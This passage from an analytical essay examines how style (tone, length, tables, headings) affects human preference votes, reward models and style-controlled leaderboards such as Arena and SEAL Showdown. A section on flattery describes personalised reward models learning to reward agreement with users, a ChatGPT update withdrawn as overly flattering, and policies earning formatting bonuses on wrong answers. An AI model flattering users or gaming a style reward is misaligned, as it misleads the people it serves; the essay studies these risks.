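In the version that lets tastes vary by prompt, fitted to 85,257 comparisons, including a table adds 0.21 to an answer's utility, about as much as six more points for the model on a hundred-point index of benchmark scores. Tentative wording lowers utility by 0.22. A positive tone adds only 0.05, which raises the chance of beating an otherwise identical neutral answer from 50% to about 51%. In Chen and colleagues' table, positive answers beat neutral ones 59% of the time. The two studies label tone differently and cover different votes, but the gap suggests that much of the raw advantage comes from other qualities of friendly answers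 and the models that write them. The estimated spread around the 0.05 average also implies that around 45% of users would prefer the neutral tone.

Caoui then estimates consumer surplus, the benefit that users get from the models on offer. Between July 2024 and July 2025 it rose by 38% if people choose the best model for each prompt, and by 54% if they stay with one company. To see how much of this came from style, Caoui recalculates the 2025 figure with every model's answers given the average style of 2024. This removes 39% of the gain in the first case and 42% in the second. It removes 44 to 47% of the gain for practical advice and 29 to 32% for coding. If American users each got $98 of value a month in 2024, as a survey estimates, the total gain is worth $37 to $53 per user per month, of which style would account for about $15 to $22.

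In these sums, votes measure welfare, so a user who picks a well-formatted false answer over a plain true one counts as better off. Caoui describes the votes as revealed preferences that may not match objective notions of capability. That description is reasonable, but counting the votes as benefits to users also assumes that people choose what is good for them.

The division between style and intelligence is also uncertain. Benchmark scores describe a model as a whole, so if its longer answers are also more complete, the analysis attributes the value of that completeness to length. Caoui acknowledges this but counts length as style in the main analysis, where it has the largest weight of any style feature, and as intelligence only in a separate check. The dollar figures are also weak because they rely on a percentage change in utility, which depends on where zero is. Caoui sets zero at the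 point where users call an answer bad, which treats such an answer as worthless. Moving the zero would change the dollar figures but not the proportion due to style.

### Quick votes and considered preferences

People may choose between two answers within seconds, and they might choose differently on reflection. This is less of a problem for style than for substance, because readers can often tell in a few seconds that a tone is grating but can't check a proof that fast. If quick votes are unreliable, they should be least reliable about substance, and developers already use them to judge substance.

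Making a reward model style-invariant assumes, rather than shows, that people would on reflection be exactly indifferent between two presentations of the same content. That is a strong claim, and the fact that people voted quickly is not evidence for it. Asking them again after they have used the answers would be a better way to learn their considered preferences.

This reply works better for a single answer than for hundreds. An exclamation that pleases a reader once may be tiresome by the fiftieth time, and a vote on one pair of answers cannot measure that change. There are some signs of this in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). In January 2026 the company made the default personality of one ChatGPT model more conversational. In March it cut back on teaser phrases such as "You'll never believe…", and in May it announced fewer "overly long or bullet-heavy responses". Length and lists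 both had positive coefficients in Chen and colleagues' regression, so OpenAI apparently thinks everyday users want less of them than Arena votes would suggest. This is more a reason to measure taste over a longer period than to ignore it, since the same notes describe tone as one of the things people notice every day.

### The removal of GPT-4o

People who have used one model for months can judge its manner better than someone comparing two answers. In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o, which had been the default since May 2024. Willison (2025) pointed out that users got no transition period. Many long-time users complained in public, and many of the complaints were about GPT-5's manner rather than its faults. Fortune (2025) reported that users found GPT-5 colder and harsher, more like an "overworked secretary" than a friend.

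Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users. In a post quoted in Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*, chief executive Sam Altman admitted that the company had underestimated how much people cared about what they liked in GPT-4o, "even if GPT-5 performs better in most ways". According to OpenAI (2026), some subscribers had said they needed more time to move their creative work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth". The company gave later models controls for warmth and enthusiasm, and retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

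By then, OpenAI reported, only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, or about 100,000 people by the estimate in Fortune (2026). That share probably understates how common the taste for GPT-4o was, because only subscribers could choose it. If subscribers are about 5% of users, a figure Caoui takes from the *Financial Times*, then around 2% of those who could choose the model were still using it. Others may have found the newer models, with their added warmth, good enough.

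On its face, the protest is better evidence of settled taste than quick votes are. These people had used both models, some were paying, and many knew that the new one was supposed to be more capable. One told OpenAI that it didn't matter if GPT-5 was smarter, because "A lot of smart people are assholes." The remark comes from *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026), which studies the protest through 1,482 English posts from nine days in August 2025.

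The same posts also support other explanations. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work. Lai found that anger at losing the choice of model helped turn individual complaints into a protest about rights, which could happen whatever the model's style. The posts came from only 381 accounts, all using the protest's hashtag, so they are weak evidence of how common these feelings were among ChatGPT's users.

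A larger study, Wu's *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), tried to separate people's reasons for keeping GPT-4o. It collected 61,846 posts up to March 2026 and used a language model to classify them. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason, 31% mentioned the model's interaction style or the quality of its responses, 37% mentioned trust or a relationship with it, and 29% mentioned users' rights. But only 749 posts gave style or quality as their sole reason, and 42% of the posts that mentioned style or quality also mentioned trust or the relationship. The writer of a Reddit post quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* gave both kinds of reason, praising GPT-4o's warmth and crediting the model with helping them through depression.

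*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) interprets the protest over GPT-4o's replacement as grief at losing an attachment rather than a rational assessment of lost capability. This leaves out the possibility most relevant here, that people liked how GPT-4o wrote and would have liked it even if they had never used it before. Grief doesn't rule this out, because enjoying a model's style is a likely reason to become attached to it. Habit is a simpler explanation for the protest, since almost any replacement would feel wrong for a while after months with one model.

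Arena voters don't know which model wrote which answer, so attachment to a model can hardly explain why they prefer a warm tone. They may still have voted in haste, or preferred the warm answers because those answers were also better in other ways. Someone who spent six months asking for GPT-4o back was not acting in haste, but may have been attached to the model. Together, the two kinds of evidence make it likely that some users have a real and lasting preference about tone. To find out how many, researchers could have people use two unlabelled models for several weeks each.

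### What structure does for the reader

The argument from usefulness does not depend on what anyone enjoys, only on whether features such as headings help people understand a text.

*Caption it! The impact of headings on learning from texts* (Prinz-Weiß and König, 2023) reports an experiment in which 51 university students each read five texts of about 500 words, on subjects such as diatoms and El Niño. For 25 students, chosen at random, each paragraph had a question in bold above it. The other 26 read the same paragraphs without headings. Afterwards, the students answered six questions on each text, three about details and three that required inferences.

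Students given headings answered an average of 1.54 out of three inference questions correctly, against 0.82 for the others. The averages differed by one standard deviation (an effect size of $d = 1.00$), but with so few students this estimate is rough, and the true effect could plausibly be between about 0.4 and 1.6. The headings group also scored higher on questions about details, 1.82 against 1.50 ($d = 0.52$), but this difference was not statistically significant. Both groups spent about the same time reading.

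Prinz-Weiß and König also asked the students before the test how many questions they expected to get right. On inference questions, those without headings overestimated their scores by 0.42 on average, while those with headings were close to accurate ($d = 0.68$). The headings did not make students feel they understood more than they did, as a tidy layout might. The students liked the headings as well as benefiting from them, rating them 4.08 out of 5 for giving an overview and only 1.56 for disrupting their reading.

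The headings were less clearly just a matter of style. They added no facts, but they were questions about the relationships and processes in the text, and the inference questions tested the same kind of thing. Prinz-Weiß and König suggest that this match may explain why the headings helped more with inferences than with details. A heading that points out what is important arguably tells the reader something, and a plainer label might help less.

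Other studies find benefits of varying size. Prinz-Weiß and König cite a 2018 meta-analysis by Schneider and colleagues in which signals of a text's organisation, such as headings and summaries, improved retention by 0.71 standard deviations. Richter, Scheiter and Eitel (2016), in *Data for meta-analysis*, pooled experiments with 2,464 participants on signals that connect text with pictures. They found a correlation of 0.17 between signalling and comprehension, equivalent to a $d$ of about 0.35, and the signals mainly helped learners who knew little about the subject. Lorch and Péry-Woodley note in a review of research on headings that a title can also mislead readers by emphasising one topic. This is still an effect on what people take from a text, so it doesn't support the view that presentation makes no difference.

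Wording can matter as well as layout. In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025), Google researchers used a language model to simplify 31 texts on subjects including medicine, law and finance while losing as little content as possible. They randomly assigned 4,563 people to read either the originals or the simplified versions. Those who read the simplified texts rated the task 0.33 points easier on a five-point scale, which is a benefit in itself to someone with a lot to read.

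All of this supports rewarding headings in a long explanation for a newcomer, but it gives much less support to a general bonus for formatting and none to a bonus for cheerfulness. Votes can roughly test whether people choose formatting because it is useful, since useful formatting should win more often in some tasks than in others. Caoui's estimates for tables fit this pattern. Users value tables when seeking information or practical advice, but tables do little for writing tasks and sometimes count against an answer. Bold type fits the pattern less well. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of the French comparison site Compar:IA, found that bold type was associated with winning in most kinds of task, while headings and lists had a statistically significant association in only a few. The broad preference for bold type seems to reflect a general liking, or a general impression of quality,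 more than usefulness for a particular task, though the study sorted prompts into tasks by keyword and treats the result as exploratory.

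## The case for rewarding style only where it fits the request and the reader

If tables help people who want practical advice but do little for people who want a story, a reward model that gives every table the same bonus will misjudge stories, and one that ignores tables will misjudge advice. The middle position is that both errors come from fixing the value of a style in advance. Style should stay in the reward, but its weight should depend on the request and the user, so the score $r(x,y)$ becomes $r_u(x,y)$ for user $u$.

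Some reward models seem to depend too little on the request. *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trained six reward models on OpenAssistant, a public set of conversations with human rankings, and then replaced every prompt in the test data with the words "empty prompt". The models picked the same answer as before in 88 to 92% of pairs, so they can't have been judging whether a style suited the request. These were weak reward models, right only 56 to 64% of the time with the real prompts, and stronger ones may do better.

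Another problem is that users want different styles. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the example of one user who prefers a formal answer and another who prefers a casual one. A shared reward model averages their preferences and scores the answers about equally, which satisfies neither user. A style-invariant model would also score the answers about equally. Equal scores can therefore mean either that nobody cares about formality or that everybody does and they disagree.

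### How far individual users differ from the crowd

*Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) looked for such disagreement in votes from Chatbot Arena. From a public dataset of 13,383 users, it kept the 115 who had voted at least 25 times and ranked the models separately for each.

They did this in two ways. The first was Elo, a rating system from chess, in which every model starts with 1,000 points and gains or loses some after each vote. If models $a$ and $b$ have ratings $R_a$ and $R_b$, the expected score of $a$ is

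$$E_a = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_b - R_a)/400}}$$

and a win earns it $32(1 - E_a)$ points, so beating a higher-rated model earns more. The second was to fit a Bradley-Terry model to all of a user's votes at once. They then compared each user's ranking with the aggregate one, leaving out models that the user had never judged. Their measure was Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones.

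The correlation averaged 0.43 with Elo and ranged from −0.32 to 0.90. It averaged 0.04 with Bradley-Terry and was below 0.1 for 57% of users. Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that aggregate rankings are misleading for most users.

That conclusion is too strong because each user cast few votes. Users averaged 59 prompts each, spread over as many as 20 models, so a typical model appeared in about six of a user's comparisons. A win rate based on six votes has a standard error of about 20 percentage points. Even if all 115 users had the same tastes, their rankings would differ a great deal by chance.

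The gap between the two correlations also suggests noise. Both methods used the same votes, so a difference in taste can't explain why one gives 0.43 and the other 0.04. One possible explanation is that Bradley-Terry estimates are unstable with so little data. If a model wins all of its two or three comparisons, its estimated strength grows without limit unless the method constrains it. Gârbacea and colleagues suggest instead that Elo smooths individual rankings towards the aggregate. This seems less likely, because each user's Elo ratings come from that user's votes alone, and any smoothing pulls the models towards equal ratings rather than the aggregate order. Splitting each user's votes in half and checking whether the halves give similar rankings would help to separate taste from chance.

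The study's other main result is that a user's prompts help predict that user's ratings. The researchers described each person by the topics they asked about and by how they wrote, for example in full sentences or in fragments. A neural network trained on 97 users predicted the ratings of the remaining 18. Its average error was lower than that of a guess based on the average user, by 35% on Elo ratings and 12% on Bradley-Terry ratings. Pure noise would not be predictable, so this is some evidence of real differences between users. However, the researchers chose the network's design by its performance on the same 18 people, so the improvement looks larger than it would be on new users.

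"Style" here means how users write their prompts, not how models write their answers. Someone who writes formal questions about history may favour a model because its answers about history are accurate. The disagreements that Zhang and colleagues traced to verbosity and format are more direct evidence that people differ over the style of answers.

### Training on explicit style instructions

The most direct way to make a reward depend on the request is to train on requests that specify a style. Researchers usually test this with length, because a program can count words. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), from Meta and New York University, argues that the answers to many questions have no correct length unless the context is known. A request for information about the tennis player Coco Gauff might call for a few sentences or several pages, depending on whether the user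 is listening to a voice assistant or reading on a laptop.

The method adds word limits to existing preference pairs. Suppose the cheerful egg recipe, at 49 words, beat the plain paragraph, at 17. With a limit of 59 words, both answers fit and the cheerful one still wins. With a limit of 30, only the paragraph fits, so the label flips in its favor.

After direct preference optimisation on ordinary pairs, Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, broke 65.8% of the word limits in a test of 802 prompts. Adding the new pairs reduced this to 7.1%. Penalising long answers regardless of the prompt reduced it only to 45.0%, as expected under the middle position, since a general push towards brevity is a poor substitute for following the instruction. On prompts without a limit, the new pairs made little difference to the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo (9.9% with them, 8.6% without).

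Flipping labels can harm a reward model's judgment of quality, because it trains the model to prefer the worse response. Cai and colleagues trained four reward models on flipped pairs. The models learned to enforce limits with 86 to 95% accuracy, but their accuracy on quality did not consistently improve. It fell from 59.0% to 51.3% in one model, hardly changed in two, and rose by 4.5 points in the fourth, so the harm is less consistent than Cai and colleagues suggest.

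Their alternative, response-conditioned Bradley-Terry modelling, holds the answer fixed and compares two prompts:

$$P(x \succ x' \mid y) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x',y)\big)$$

For the winning answer in each original pair, they write a second prompt with a limit that the answer breaks, and train the model to score the answer higher under the original prompt. For the losing answer, they write a second prompt with a limit that the answer meets, and train the model to score it higher under the new prompt. If the cook asks for 30 words or fewer, the cheerful recipe's score should fall and the paragraph's should rise. Each comparison scores a single recipe under two prompts, so none of the original preference labels has to be reversed.

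Both halves are necessary, because when the researchers used only the winning answers, the model learned to give lower scores whenever the prompt contained a limit, even if the answer met it.

With both halves, accuracy at enforcing length limits rose from about 50% to 85–93%. The models also became less biased towards length when the prompt set no limit. On test pairs that GPT-4o had rewritten to remove the usual advantage of longer answers, accuracy rose from 54–61% to 70–73%. ODIN, which separates the length part of the score from the rest and discards it, reached 56–68%.

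The reason this bias shrinks is not obvious. If a reward model just added a length bonus to a quality score, the bonus would be the same on both sides of each new comparison and would cancel out. Cai and colleagues propose that once a model has learned to recognise length explicitly, it relies less on length as a hidden cue. Their results fit this explanation but don't establish it.

A policy trained against one of these reward models wrote answers less than half as long as those of a policy trained against the ordinary version. It beat the starting model in 49% of comparisons, while the other policy did so in 40%. GPT-4o judged the comparisons with instructions that listed conciseness as a criterion, so part of the gain comes from brevity itself. The same method could in principle teach a model to follow requests about tone, but judging whether an answer is warm enough is harder than counting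 its words.

### Fitting the reward to a person

Users who never state a preference still leave evidence of one in their earlier conversations. *P-GenRM* (2026) presents a reward model that uses this history, along with any criteria the user has given, to write a description of what the user wants in the current context. The model then turns the description into a list of weighted criteria and scores the answers against them.

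*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests how well reward models can serve individuals, using 2,830 questions on arts, lifestyle and society. Each question comes from a different user and has a list of points that the user wanted the answer to address. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, wrote one answer that followed the list and another that deliberately avoided it. The reward model is correct if it picks the first.

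Human annotators rated every answer from 1 to 5. The preferred answers averaged 4.8 to 4.9 on the user's criteria, and the rejected ones about 1.5. Ma and colleagues describe the two sets as equal in general quality, but the preferred answers were also rated somewhat more helpful, averaging 4.9 to 5.0 against 4.3 to 4.6.

Gemini 3 Flash was also the best judge, with 72.4% accuracy on arts, 75.9% on lifestyle and 75.5% on society. In this main test, the general reward models had no information about the user. A model without that information should score 50% if the answers differ only in how well they suit one person. Ma and colleagues attribute the higher scores to an overlap between personal and general preferences. In one of their examples, a user with a problem at work wanted advice on talking to a supervisor, which many other people would want too. The difference in helpfulness probably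 also contributed.

Adding the user's raw history to the prompt made general reward models less accurate. They did better when a separate model first converted the history into a list of likely criteria, and often scored higher than they had with no history. Given the true criteria, Gemini 3 Flash scored 98 to 99%. A high score was expected because the same criteria had produced the answers, but it shows that the model can apply a person's preferences once it has them. The hard part is inferring those preferences from the person's earlier requests.

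Ma and colleagues also checked whether style alone was enough to identify the right answer. They trained simple classifiers on features such as sentence length, punctuation and the frequency of words like "the" and "of". These classifiers picked the right answer 61 to 65% of the time, well above chance and better than several of the reward models, though the researchers take this as evidence that style is not a reliable shortcut. In a second, more convincing check, another language model paraphrased every answer. The accuracy of six reward models changed by at most 2.1 points, so they were probably not relying much on wording.

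Success on this benchmark is weak evidence about style, because the criteria mostly concern what an answer should cover. The *EVALUESTEER* benchmark is more relevant because it tests style preferences. It is also unclear whether a better score on the first benchmark produces a better policy. Ma and colleagues trained policies against six reward models and found a rank correlation of only 0.37 between benchmark accuracy and how well the policies met users' criteria, which could easily be chance with so few models.

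### Letting users choose the style

A developer could avoid guessing which style each user wants by leaving style out of the general reward and giving users a control for it. OpenAI offers such controls in ChatGPT, though its reward models may still reward style. In November 2025, it added Professional, Candid and Quirky to its preset personalities. Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* reports that in December it added settings for warmth, enthusiasm, emoji, and headers and lists, each with the options more, less or default. OpenAI's help page, *Characteristics in ChatGPT*, also mentions brevity and says the settings change the style of answers while keeping "the same capabilities".

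The controls were still there in October 2026, when Komando (2026) counted five of them in *These settings make ChatGPT stop sounding like a cheerleader* and wrote that most people had never opened them. That is a consumer columnist's impression, not a survey finding, but it would be surprising if most users had changed the defaults. Dissatisfied users can change the settings, but OpenAI still has to choose how warm and how long default answers should be, and the settings don't help it make that choice.

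Style settings also need a reward that responds to style. To train a language model to follow a "fewer emoji" setting, the reward model has to score an answer with fewer emoji higher when that setting is on. The setting is in effect a style instruction attached to every request, so it needs the same kind of training as a word limit. A developer can be indifferent to style only when the user hasn't expressed a preference.

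A personality setting also applies to every conversation, but the same person may want numbered steps in a recipe and none in a letter. OpenAI's help page *Customizing your ChatGPT personality* says that saved memories and instructions given during a conversation can override the chosen personality. That helps users who notice that the style doesn't fit and correct it.

### Requests that state no style

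Few people say how they want an answer written. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* found that only three of the 805 prompts in AlpacaEval, a standard test of instruction following, set a length limit. A reward that responded only to explicit instructions would therefore leave style unsettled for nearly every prompt.

A reward model can instead learn which kinds of request call for which style. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, contrast "Explain to me like I'm five", where they expect users to want a longer answer, with a question about what gives garlic its spice. Their reward model has three parts. One scores quality, and training penalises any correlation between this score and length. Another scores length. A third reads only the prompt and produces a weight $w(x)$, so that the total is

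$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{quality}}(x,y) + w(x)\, r_{\text{length}}(x,y)$$

Setting $w(x)$ to zero everywhere would give a model that ignores length, and a constant $w(x)$ would give the usual fixed bonus. The table compares this adaptive version with an ordinary reward model and two methods that suppress length for all prompts, ODIN and balancing the training data by length.

| Reward model | Accuracy (%) | Errors on length-sensitive pairs (%) | Errors on length-neutral pairs (%) |
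|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2 | 19.5 | 64.2 |
| Balanced data | 59.1 | 44.3 | 37.2 |
| ODIN | 57.9 | 45.1 | 39.1 |
| Adaptive | 63.2 | 30.5 | 46.6 |

Suppressing length everywhere more than doubled the errors on length-sensitive pairs and lowered overall accuracy. The adaptive model avoided most of that loss, though it beat the ordinary model by only one point. Its advantage was larger in reinforcement learning. GPT-4o preferred the answers of the policy trained with the adaptive model in 37% of comparisons and those of the ordinary policy in 28%, while both uniform methods lost more often than they won.

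Bu and colleagues sorted the pairs by comparing the lengths of the preferred and rejected answers, without asking what users needed. The weight $w(x)$ also comes from annotators' choices. If long answers to legal questions impress annotators without teaching them more, the model will learn to favor long answers to legal questions, which is still a bias even though it depends on context. The method predicts people's choices more precisely than a fixed bonus does, but this doesn't show whether those choices serve them.

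### New users

Fitting a reward to a person requires evidence about that person, which a new user has not yet supplied. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) proposes asking the new user a few questions. Its system first learns from other users' complete profiles which preferences tend to go together. It then chooses questions based on the new user's earlier replies and infers the rest of the profile.

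A few choices reveal more about a user's taste in style when people's preferences are strong. Suppose 60% of users favour numbered steps, 40% favour paragraphs, and each group picks its favourite 90% of the time. A new user who chooses a paragraph once has an 86% chance of belonging to the paragraph group, and a second paragraph raises that to 98%. If people pick their favourite only 60% of the time, one choice raises the probability from 40% to 50%, and five paragraphs in a row raise it only to 84%. So a personal reward can learn strong tastes quickly, and starting from the general reward loses little when tastes are weak.

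What a system learns about a user's style preferences in one subject may mislead it in another. The same paper gives the example of a user who wants rigorous derivations in mathematics but intuitive explanations in biology. The system can ask again when the task changes, but a person who wanted a quick answer about an egg may find three questions about formatting worse than an unwanted list.

### Flattery and wrong answers in the right style

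A reward model fitted to one person may learn that this person likes agreement. A general reward model averages the votes of users who enjoy praise for a bad business plan with those of users who find it useless, but a personal one may have only the first kind of vote to learn from. Averaging is a weak safeguard, though. Tech Digest's *OpenAI introduces user controls for ChatGPT tone and enthusiasm* reports that OpenAI withdrew a general, non-personalised update after users complained that ChatGPT had become overly flattering.

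One reply is to personalise only a short list of style features. The reward could be the sum of a quality score that is the same for everyone and a style score weighted for each user. A user who voted for emoji would then get more emoji, but voting for agreement would never raise the quality score of an answer that called a bad plan sound. ChatGPT's settings make a similar division. This division works well for emoji and length but less well for warmth, because the easiest way to sound warm about a bad plan is to leave out what is wrong with it.

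Written criteria, such as those that *P-GenRM* produces, are another safeguard because a developer can read them and delete any that reward agreement with the user. This works only if someone checks the criteria, and a user who enjoys the flattery has little reason to check them.

Even if a style bonus is fitted to a user who really does learn better from numbered steps, a policy can still earn it with failed proofs. Developers can restrict the bonus to correct answers when they can check them. When they can't, they can keep the bonus small relative to the score for substance, which limits the damage but still rewards the policy for formatting answers it cannot get right.

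## What style-controlled leaderboards measure

People who vote on language models' answers respond to style as well as content. A leaderboard's organiser can count that response or try to subtract it, which is much the same choice a developer faces when training a reward model. In August 2024, Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, began offering a ranking that uses regression to try to subtract the effect of style. Such a ranking measures substance only if style has no value to voters and the regression can separate style from everything that tends to accompany it, and neither condition is obviously true.

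### The regression with and without style

The ordinary leaderboard uses the Bradley-Terry model, but gives a score to each language model instead of each answer. If $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the scores of models A and B, a voter prefers A's answer with probability $\sigma(\beta_A - \beta_B)$. LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, the post in which the site's founders introduced style control, adds a term for the style of the two answers that the voter saw:

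$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma\big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma \cdot z\big)$$

Here $z$ lists the differences in style between the two answers, and $\gamma$ has one coefficient for each difference. A logistic regression estimates $\beta$ and $\gamma$ together from all the votes. The ranking uses only $\beta$, so it compares the models as if $z$ were zero.

The original version had four style features: length in tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and the numbers of Markdown headers, bold elements and lists. For each feature $f$, LMSYS took

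$$\frac{f_A - f_B}{f_A + f_B}$$

and then normalised the result. Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02, and answers of 20 and 40 tokens by 0.33, although the gap is 20 tokens both times. An answer twice as long as its rival always gets 0.33. LMSYS contrasts this with the method in AlpacaEval, which works from the raw difference and so treats a gap of 20 tokens the same way wherever it occurs.

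Because every model has its own $\beta$, the regression cannot estimate the effect of length just from wordy models winning more often. It has to use votes in which the difference in length departs from the usual difference between the two models. If a terse model wins more often when it happens to write a longer answer, the length coefficient goes up. Style control then applies that coefficient to the usual difference in length between a terse model and a wordy one.

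This extrapolation can fail because the regression assumes one length coefficient for all models and all prompts. A terse model may write at length only when there is more to say, while a wordy one pads every answer. The coefficient would then partly reflect the value of the extra content, and the control would subtract too much from the wordy model for its padding. Voters may also tire of a model that is always long, which would produce a different error.

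### How large the effect is

LMSYS fitted the regression with all four features, with formatting alone and with length alone.

| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Converting 0.249 into a probability requires knowing its unit, but the post doesn't define "normalize". The term usually means rescaling a feature so that its standard deviation is one. That reading fits LMSYS's comparison of the coefficients with one another, which would make little sense without a common scale. If that is what LMSYS did, and two models are otherwise equal, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival wins with probability $\sigma(0.249)$, or about 56%. An answer with one standard deviation more lists wins 50.8% of the time, and an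 answer one standard deviation ahead on all four features wins 58% of the time.

An advantage of six percentage points can affect rankings because top models are close together. On the 400-point Elo scale that Arena uses, a coefficient of 0.249 equals 43 points. In the Text ranking that Arena (2026) published on 22 November, only 34 points separated the first model from the fifteenth. The coefficient for length may have changed since it was measured, but even half that effect would matter to a lab that wants to rank first.

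The coefficient on lists falls from 0.111 to 0.031 when the regression also controls for length. Answers with lists tend to be long, so much of the original coefficient reflected length. The length coefficient may in turn reflect completeness, as it may in Caoui's estimates.

The effect on the 2024 ranking was large for some models.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
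| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Several models share sixth place because Arena then gave tied ranks to models whose scores it could not reliably separate. It now gives each model a unique rank and a range of plausible ranks, so the ranks here are not directly comparable with current ones. Claude 3 Opus gained more from controlling for formatting than from controlling for length, although length has by far the larger coefficient. How far a model moves depends on both how unusual its style is and how strongly voters respond to that style.

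LMSYS presented the new ranking as an answer to two questions from users: why GPT-4o-mini ranked so high, and why Claude ranked lower than their experience suggested. Controlling for style lowered GPT-4o-mini and raised Claude, as expected. This is mildly reassuring, but it is a weak test of the method, because the users who were puzzled may have been using Claude for programming, say, while most voters were asking about something else. In that case, the ordinary ranking correctly described the voters' preferences, and it didn't match the puzzled users' experience because they were using the models for different tasks.

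### Removing a bias or removing part of the quality

Suppose voters compare models A and B 1,000 times. In 500 of these comparisons, A answers with a numbered list and B with a paragraph, and A wins 350. In the other 500, both answer with paragraphs, and each wins 250. A wins 60% of the votes overall, and its whole lead comes from the comparisons in which it used a list.

In the ordinary regression, A leads by $\log(600/400) = 0.41$, which is 70 points on Arena's scale. Style control adds a term for lists, which gets a coefficient of $\log(350/150) = 0.85$, and A's lead falls to zero.

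If the steps distracted voters by making A's answers look more careful than they were, the tie is correct. Style control has removed a confounder, which is something that affects the votes but isn't part of what the ranking should measure. But if the voters were cooks who found numbered steps easier to follow at the stove, A gave them better answers in half of their conversations, so the 70-point gap was correct and the tie leaves out that advantage.

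The votes would be the same under either explanation, as with the labels in preference pairs, so the coefficients would be too. Another million votes of the same kind would make the 0.85 estimate more precise but would not help distinguish the two explanations.

Lists might also have had no effect on the voters. Perhaps A writes numbered steps when it knows a subject well, and is more often correct on those subjects. Voters would then choose A because it is right, and the regression would attribute those wins to the lists. LMSYS acknowledges this problem, noting that a model that explains its reasoning step by step will write a longer answer to a logic question and is also more likely to get it right. In that case, control removes some of the substance it was supposed to isolate, which is a problem even if style has no value.

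A later change to Arena's method is a useful comparison. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from ordinary one-model chats that it had converted into comparisons. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), these votes favoured both whichever model was on the left of the screen and models from the same company as the one that had written the earlier turns of the conversation. Arena added a regression term for each effect.

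The term for the left side of the screen works mathematically like the term for lists. Hardly anyone would object to including it, because being on the left cannot make an answer better, but that judgement comes from outside the regression. The case for including the term for the same company is a little less clear, since an answer that continues smoothly from the previous turn may be more useful to the reader. There is no agreement on whether to control for lists, and the statistics cannot settle the question.

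### What a randomised trial would add

In its 2024 post, LMSYS said it hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting. Researchers could take a model's answer, change only the formatting, for example by turning a list into prose, and choose at random which version to show against a rival's answer. Because chance decides who sees the list, it can no longer be a sign that the model knew the subject. Any difference in the win rate then comes from the list, as long as both versions have the same content.

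Arena could collect enough votes to detect these effects. At the usual 5% significance level, about 540 votes give an 80% chance of detecting a win rate of 56% against an expected 50%. Detecting an effect as small as the one for lists, a win rate of 50.8%, takes about 33,000 votes. Arena's Text ranking used 9.2 million votes in November 2026.

Such a trial would show how much of the 0.85 in the example is due to lists and how much to the subjects on which A uses them. It would not show whether the lists helped or distracted voters, because they choose the version with steps either way. To show that, the trial would need to measure something other than the vote, such as how many readers later cook the egg correctly or can answer questions about what they read. Prinz-Weiß and König's experiment with headings measured an outcome of this kind. Arena could approximate it by asking some voters,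 after they have had time to use an answer, whether they would still choose it.

A trial could also vary the content while keeping the style fixed. If voters rarely notice false facts substituted for correct ones, then even a ranking that controls for style measures accuracy poorly.

### SEAL Showdown

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a second leaderboard with style control. Scale AI, which sells data and evaluations to AI developers, collected the votes in its own chat application. During a conversation, the application sometimes offers the user two unlabeled answers, one from the current model and one from another. The user can decline before seeing them. Arena's visitors often come to compare models. Scale AI's users were in the middle of something else, so their votes are a somewhat better guide to everyday preferences. About 60% took part in three comparisons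 or fewer, so most are not enthusiasts either.

Longer answers won much more often. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than the other won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. The figures do not add up to 100% because users could also call a tie. These are raw win rates, so they also reflect other differences between the models. Google's Gemini models wrote the longest answers on the site, and if those answers were also better in other ways, part of the 67% is due to those qualities rather than length.

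Scale's regression controls for differences in token count, number of Markdown elements and loading time. It also includes a term for whether an answer came from the model the user was already talking to. The table shows ranks, including ties, for some of the 13 models.

| Model | No control | Loading time only | Length only | Formatting only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
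| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (thinking) | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro falls from first to fourth under full style control. Controlling for length alone causes the same drop, while controlling only for formatting leaves it first.

The list of style features includes loading time. Slower answers won more often, even though people dislike waiting. Scale suggests that users unconsciously take a delay as a sign of careful thought. If so, the preference for slower answers is a clear bias, and the control is right to remove it.

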